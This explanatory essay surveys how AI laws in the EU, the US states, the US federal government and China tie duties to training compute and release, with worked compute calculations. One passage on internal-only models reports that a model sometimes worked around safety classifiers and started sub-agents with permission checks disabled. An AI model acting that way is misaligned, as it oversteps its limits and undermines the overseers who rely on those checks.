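# AI rules that assume training ends before deployment begins

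## What does it mean for a rule to treat training and deployment as separate?

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) often impose duties either when a developer trains a model or when it releases one. A developer may have to notify a regulator once the computation used for training passes a set amount, or test a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Such rules treat training and deployment as separate stages because they assume the developer finishes making the model before people start using it. That assumption describes reasonably well how companies have built and sold most large models so far. It fits less well when customers retrain a model after buying access to it, or when the company adjusts the model every day based on users' feedback.

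In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, published in the online magazine Lawfare in December 2025, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argued that some regulation treats a model as a finished product with fixed abilities and would work poorly for a model that kept learning from use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, similarly argued that the model people used would differ from the one evaluators had tested. Both pieces treated general-purpose models that learn this way as something still to come, and Wilf-Townsend allowed that they might never arrive.

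In June 2026, Goemans, Altman and colleagues pointed out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a system can become more capable without further training of its underlying model if someone gives it better tools or more computing time. They also noted that many AI policies, such as export controls on chips and protections for whistleblowers, do not depend on the properties of any particular model.

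### How developers make and replace a large model

A large language model is physically a file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The resulting weights determine how the model responds to the text people give it.

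The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model to give it general abilities, feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training comes next and needs less computation but a good deal of human labour. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check for correctness. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so testing starts well before the model is finished.

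The fourth stage turns the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, and its scaffold is the software that gives it tools and a way of working. The fifth stage is deployment, which can be internal (the developer's own staff use the system) or external. Each use of the trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. In the last stage, the developer monitors and improves the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that these stages often overlap in practice, which matters when a rule needs a date on which one of them ended.

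One recent release followed this sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes how the company pre-trained and post-trained the model, saving "snapshots" along the way. The test results come from the final snapshots unless the card notes otherwise. Outside testers examined various versions, some with the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and some without. Anthropic then released one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers.

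Developers normally improve a released model by releasing a new version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for programmers, each model identifier points to a single snapshot, and the company does not update its weights. Claude Fable 5.2, which followed Fable 5.1, therefore has its own identifier. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered users who complained that Claude 3 had got worse since launch. In the reply, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that the model is one static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. Anthropic also says in its documentation that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the logic for choosing each word can all change while the model stays fixed, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

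Companies have an engineering reason to leave a deployed model's weights unchanged. A model that learns a new task tends to lose some of its skill at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Goemans and colleagues give this as the reason today's language models are largely static. New training could also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, that tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's abilities.

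### Why a test of fixed weights lasts

Suppose a government institute tests a model and writes a report on it before the model goes into service. The report is useful to the public because the model in service is the one the institute tested.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses *z* for everything inside a system that can affect its next answer: the weights, the conversation so far and any stored notes. The system's answer to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution, p(· | *z*, *x*). In a completely frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution depends on *x* alone. An evaluator can ask such a system the same dangerous question a thousand times and count the harmful answers to estimate a probability that holds for every user and will still hold next year. Once *z* changes, the estimate describes an earlier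 state of the system.

Hardly any system now in use is frozen in that strict sense, since even a simple chatbot's reply depends on what the user typed a minute earlier. When people call a model frozen, they usually mean only that its weights are fixed and each new session starts from the same point. This is still enough for test results to stay valid, because a tester can reach any state a user can by typing the same conversation, and nothing one user does changes what the next one gets.

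Fixed weights keep a test result from going out of date while the model and its surroundings stay the same, but they do not make the test a good one. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs with the tools and time they have, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Users rely on this constancy as well. People who work with a system learn when to trust it and how to read its warnings, and an unannounced update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for a user's inability to understand why the same input now produces a different output. A doctor in acute care may have access to an update's documentation but no realistic chance of reading it. Ferrario and Hatherley do not conclude that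 updates should stop, since a system that never changes can become less suited to the conditions it works in.

### Four assumptions

A rule built on the sequence of training, testing and release depends on some or all of these assumptions:

1. The model that evaluators test is the model that people use.
2. The amount of computation spent on training indicates what a model can do.
3. Only the developer changes the model.
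4. Risk begins at release.

They are worth keeping apart, because a system can break one of them and leave the others standing.

The first assumption depends mainly on the model's weights staying fixed. Test reports rely on this assumption, and so do the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and limits, because each describes the model at one moment. Accident investigators rely on it too, because they need to know which version was running.

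The second has a solid basis in research on scaling, which found that performance improves predictably, along a power law, as developers use more computation for training. Regulators can therefore use training compute, measured in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP), as a proxy for ability when deciding which models matter. Wilf-Townsend cites provisions of the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, that do this. The link between training compute and ability has weakened somewhat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute. Goemans and colleagues, who make this point most strongly, still expect the underlying model to matter, and they concede that many of the best-known gains from tools and scaffolds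 came from systems built on models at or near the frontier.

Wilf-Townsend explains why the third assumption has been so convenient. The large AI companies know the most about how models work and create both their abilities and their safeguards, so they are able to carry out the duties placed on them. If ordinary use could permanently alter a model, some control over its abilities and safeguards would pass to people who mostly cannot test it and would not know what to look for.

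The fourth mainly concerns timing. Testing a product just before release is early enough only if little can go wrong before then. That is more plausible if the product sits unused until launch than if the developer's own staff already use it.

### Ways to change a system, and five cases

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 ways engineers can change a trained model and classifies them by, among other things, what changes and how long the change lasts. For the purposes of regulation, most of them can be sorted by whether the weights change, who makes the change, and whether it lasts.

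Whether a change alters the weights matters partly because it affects how easily the change can be undone. If an agent picks up something harmful from a stored document, someone can delete the document, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Whether a change lasts determines whether it can build up and whether it can reach anyone beyond the session in which it arose. Who makes the change matters because a legal duty has to fall on somebody, although Afdideh and colleagues do not include it in their six dimensions and an engineer might not need it.

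| Change | Do the weights change? | Who makes the change? | Does it last? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Yes | The developer | Until the next version | |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Yes, in the customer's variant | The customer, with the provider's tools | Yes | A |
| Online learning | Yes | The provider, from users' behaviour | Yes, and it accumulates | B |
| In-context adaptation | No | Whoever supplies the text | Until the session ends | |
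| Agent memory | No | The agent, as it works | Until someone deletes or rewrites it | C |
| New tools, scaffold or more inference compute | No | The developer, a customer or an outsider | As long as the set-up stays in place | D |

In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes only from what the model has read during the session. It is the mildest entry because it disappears when the session ends. Later sections test the rules against five cases, four of which are the lettered rows.

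In case A, a customer fine-tunes a tested model through the provider's own service. Wilf-Townsend imagines a software company that retrains a general model for insurance after the original developer has taken effective precautions against racial discrimination. In that example, the tool starts to discriminate later, through an insurance agent's gradual influence as they use it. But the retraining alone means that the deployed weights are not the ones the developer tested.

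Case B is a provider that updates a model's weights daily from user feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Some programmers object when it refuses a request, and most of them have honest reasons. The updates therefore reward the assistant for giving way, and over thousands of exchanges it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. According to Wilf-Townsend, the company behind Cursor, a real coding assistant, already updates one of its models several times a day.

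In case C, an agent keeps notes and procedures for months while its weights stay fixed. Such notes can measurably improve the agent's performance. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, access to lasting notes in files improved its performance three times more than it did for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In case D the same weights get new tools and more inference compute. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Extra computation can also make a model more capable. Goemans and colleagues cite a small model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers gave it a better way to use computation on each answer.

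Case E, a model that only its developer uses, bears on the assumption that risk begins at release. It has no row in the table because nothing about the system needs to change. Some laws may still apply to such models, as Andrš (2026) argues about the EU's AI Act in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. As an example of what can happen in-house, Anthropic found while monitoring internal use that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in rare cases and, very rarely, started subordinate agents with their permission checks switched off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

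## Which rules depend on a training run or a release?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States mostly use training compute to decide which developers a rule covers, and a model's release to decide when the main duties apply. A company can cross a compute threshold and have very few duties until it offers the model to someone else. Other events trigger some duties, such as an accident, a set date or a regulator's decision. China's main rules don't use compute and instead depend on the service a company offers to the public.

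### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets basic duties for every provider of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have additional duties. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes this threshold as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

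The earliest duty in the act depends on that threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official online edition of the provision, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to a recital, developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Suppose a company schedules a three-month run that will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate. The model passes the threshold after a month, but the company knew on the first day that it would, so the two weeks run out while the model is still below the threshold.

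The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the act. A provider that disputes a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

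Most of the other duties depend on "placing on the market", the EU product law term for supplying a model in the EU for the first time. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act applies to any provider that does this, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and sells that product. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

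Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. Many providers follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that do not must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, under the provision reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

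A provider that has completed its tests and paperwork may release the model without a licence and without waiting for the Commission to examine that work.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can evaluate models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials may demand access to a model's weights and to the machines that host it, and may ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. They can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

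In urgent cases the Commission may keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before formally opening proceedings. Unusually among the rules in this section, it may also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Officials can use all of these powers at any point after release, so the EU regime depends less on the release date than its list of provider duties suggests.

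In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation made only one change to the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. The Commission still assesses whether a code of practice is adequate, but it can no longer approve the code through a formal implementing act. The regulation also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sole charge of most AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

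The larger changes concern "high-risk" systems, a separate category defined by use. Companies now have until December 2027 to meet the main requirements for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

### California, New York and Illinois

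California's governor approved Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and the law took effect at the start of 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an archived copy of the statute, whose definitions New York and Illinois later adopted with few changes.

A "frontier model" is a general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. If the developer and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

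A start-up can become a frontier developer on the day it starts a training run, but whether it counts as a large one depends on its revenue in the previous year. A company with billions in investment and few sales could therefore train the biggest model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties on large developers.

A developer's main duty is to have a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It owes another report if it later changes the model substantially and deploys the result. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card like those Anthropic already publishes.

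Under the statute, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to let the third party develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore let an outside laboratory test a model for months without having to produce a transparency report. Nor does a developer ever have to produce one for a model that only it uses (case E), although large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risks of internal use.

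Two features weaken the transparency report. A developer may publish it at the moment of release, so officials have no guaranteed time to read it and object beforehand. SB 53 also prescribes no particular test. A large developer must write, publish, and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses its models against them, and reviews the results when it decides whether to deploy. A company that promised only a weak test would have to run only that test, though announcing it would be embarrassing.

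Other duties in SB 53 do not depend on a release. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York nearly adopted a much stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments dropped the prohibition. They also replaced the compute-based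 test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

The remaining provisions of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* take effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follow SB 53, including its definition of "deploy". The Act sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has occurred or has good reason to believe so.

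New York also has a filing requirement that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Because the rule covers developing as well as deploying, it can apply before any release. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't have to describe a model unless the state office that designs the form asks for that. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes.

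Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same compute and revenue tests as the earlier state laws, and the transparency report is due at the same point. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every year from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

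Illinois adds an independent audit, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. They report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and on the quality of its internal controls, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report. Because the audit is annual, a developer would need one even in a year when it released nothing. The auditor examines the company's conduct and could give a clean report without testing any model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the framework duty and the audit.

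Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's view fits the statutes better on whom the rules cover and when a transparency report is due, since the statutes share most of their wording. They differ on the deadlines for reporting incidents, on the filings and on the audit.

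### Federal rules in the United States

For a little over a year, a federal reporting rule applied earlier in a model's development than any of these. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The interim threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

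In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this a quarterly duty that would cover training planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. All three state laws nevertheless use the order's 10^26 threshold.

Federal policy has since moved partway back toward pre-release testing. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for testing. In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the executive branch had "reversed course toward pre-release evaluation". Because the framework is voluntary, the order adds no legal duty to those under state law.

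The FRONTIER Act, a bill that has not become law, would add several such rules. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees. Restrepo, relying on a summary by the bill's sponsors, reports that it would again use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed verifiers to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards continually. According to Restrepo, the question of whether a national standard should override state laws has held up federal legislation for years.

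### Filing and registration

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

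The assessment is more specific than anything in the American laws. A Chinese standards committee set out the details in February 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs a second bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them.

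Whether a company has to file again after an update depends on what has changed. The Interim Measures borrow their filing procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days to amend its filing when the details in it change. The listed details include the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it, but not the model's weights. The standards committee separately told companies to repeat their assessment after important updates, but did not say how large an update must be to count as important. In case B, where a provider updates a model every day from user feedback, the provider would have to decide which days' changes were important enough to require a new assessment.

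China's filing system is largely a register of services, while New York and Illinois will have registers of developers. The closest thing to a register of models is the EU's list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and update while protecting trade secrets.

Some proposals would create a fuller register. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, called for a national registry of large AI models in the United States, so that the government would at least know which ones existed. If a register lists models that keep changing, officials have to decide when an altered model needs a new entry. Listing companies instead avoids that problem but gives officials much less information.

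### Testing by agreement

Governments also test models before release, though no law requires developers to cooperate. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

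That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way. The institutes presented their findings as preliminary and did not certify either model as safe.

Agreements of this kind have let government scientists see models earlier than any of the state laws guarantee. But the developer decides whether to take part, which version to share, and how long before launch to share it. The agreement gives the testers no power to stop the release, even if they find something alarming.

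### Why lawmakers act before release

One practical reason to base rules on training compute and release dates is that a company can predict them. It knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before paying for it, and it chooses its own launch date. If a rule depended on a model's capabilities, the company would be unsure of its duties until it had trained and tested the model. California's legislature wrote this concern into SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how well developers can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them. It must also look for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify.

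Compute thresholds also keep the number of regulated companies small. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions, and that only a handful of companies make models with systemic risk. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that models from such companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need further laws.

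The strongest argument is that some harm cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no regulator can recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model or add safeguards, so discovering a problem late does less harm. But the company cannot undo any help the model has already given an attacker.

Penalties imposed after a catastrophe would do little to deter one. The three state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest civil penalty for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million. Developers may also face lawsuits, but courts can award damages only after people have been hurt.

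Lawmakers and testers have the least evidence when they act early. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), a study of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments that respond too soon may entrench policies that do not work, while those that wait may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a partial solution because the law makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

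These are all good reasons to check a model before release, but they do not show that the checks can end there. Lawmakers mostly did not assume so, as they added incident reports, yearly reviews and, in Illinois, audits. Still, in all three states, the duty to describe a particular model and its risks to the public is due at release.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it covers | What starts the main duty | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
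|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Placing a model on the EU market | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training data | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Meeting the threshold, or knowing that the model will meet it | Notify within two weeks; evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | As above |
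| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Deployment to a third party | Publish a transparency report; large developers also follow a published framework | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same tests as California | Deployment; for the disclosure statement, developing, deploying or operating a model | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
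| Illinois, SB 315 | Same tests as California | Deployment; for the audit, the calendar | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Companies developing models above 10^26 operations | Training, or plans to train | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Agreement | Voluntary testing | In place since June 2026 |
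| US FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in tiers by size | Would depend on the tier | Publish a framework, report incidents; the largest hire licensed verifiers | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Offering a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Assess security, file the algorithm, amend the filing when its details change | In force since August 2023 |
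| UK and US institutes | Developers that choose to take part | Agreement, usually before a major release | Give testers access to the model | Voluntary |

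## How is training compute counted, and what does it still tell a regulator?

A compute threshold works only if a developer can put a number on its training run. For a large language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) the model reads in training. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to read each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

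Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that its developer trains on 13 trillion tokens (1.3 × 10^13):

6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little over three-quarters of the EU's 10^25, so the law does not presume systemic risk, and the provider releases the model under the basic rules. Suppose it then keeps training the model on users' feedback, as in case B, and spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The total reaches 10^25 after eleven months and 1.02 × 10^25 after twelve. The presumption applies only above 10^25, so it starts in the twelfth month. The example assumes heavy updating, with enough compute each month to train the model on about 330 billion more tokens, but each month adds only about 2.6% to the original run's compute.

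Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. One model in the annex to the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on H100 processors. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two methods often give different results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared them on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 7.8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.01 × 10^25. The permitted error would cover almost a year of the updates in the example.

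### What goes into the count

The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute. The Commission generally tells providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, in particular any used directly to update its parameters. California's SB 53 has a shorter rule that, in AGORA's copy of the statute, includes compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer.

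| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away | Count | No specific rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out | No specific rule |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Leave out | No specific rule |
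| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Leave out | No specific rule |
| Testing the model | Leave out | No specific rule |
| Updates after release | Count, on the Commission's reading | Count, if they are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or otherwise "material" |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute for phi-4, a model known for its heavy use of such data.

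Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model writes many answers, something scores them, and then the weights are updated. The updates clearly count, but the Commission doesn't say whether the answers are synthetic data. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from the move took about 10^11. A developer who counted only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games were useful mainly for training the version of the program that had played them.

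It is also unclear whether the count includes updates after release. A recital to the AI Act describes the count as covering work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". A provider could argue from this that the count stops at launch, in which case the model in the example stays at 7.8 × 10^24. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats whatever the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

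If the Commission is right, the provider in the example may have to notify it well before the twelfth month. A provider that had planned a year of monthly updates by launch could foresee crossing the threshold, so its two weeks to notify would start at launch.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The annex explicitly excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's count. A law-firm blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), says the same guidelines do count the original model's compute towards the smaller one, but given the annex's wording this is probably wrong. However, the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, so a student might still fall under the rules as a version of its teacher.

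Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never sells it, and releases only a student model that falls below the threshold. They estimate that a student can need as little as a tenth of its teacher's compute to reach similar ability. The teacher would be a case E model, used only in-house, and this approach would avoid the rules only if regulators failed to check for such models.

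SB 53 may not count daily updates, because each one may be too small to be "material" by itself. This would matter for a model that started just below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it hardly matters for the model in the example, which would need another 38 years of updates to reach that threshold.

### The argument for a first filter

Nobody in this debate seems to think training compute measures danger directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known defence of using it, calls it an imperfect proxy. Heim and Koessler favour it because it tracks a model's ability through the scaling laws and because outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. It is also hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute will usually get a worse model. They argue that regulators should use a compute threshold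 to decide which models to examine, and then use tests of ability to decide which safeguards those models need.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, agrees, describing a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It also calls for a way to update the number, because algorithms keep improving. The article cites research suggesting that every nine months, better algorithms add about as much as doubling the training compute would. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 in late 2026.

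Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again every time someone fine-tuned a model. The second reason still applies, but the first was out of date within about a year, as developers began using large amounts of compute to train models to reason.

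### Why equal compute can produce unequal models

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised compute thresholds more broadly in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), lists better data, new architectures and later optimisation as ways to improve a model without more training compute. It also warns that developers may design models to stay under the threshold.

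Cohere points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' sizes, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Cohere also develops models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker raised some real difficulties, but think she misjudged what thresholds are for.

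Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, so the total gave a fair idea of what a model could do. Developers now put much more compute into reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. An extra FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model's abilities far more than an extra FLOP of pre-training.

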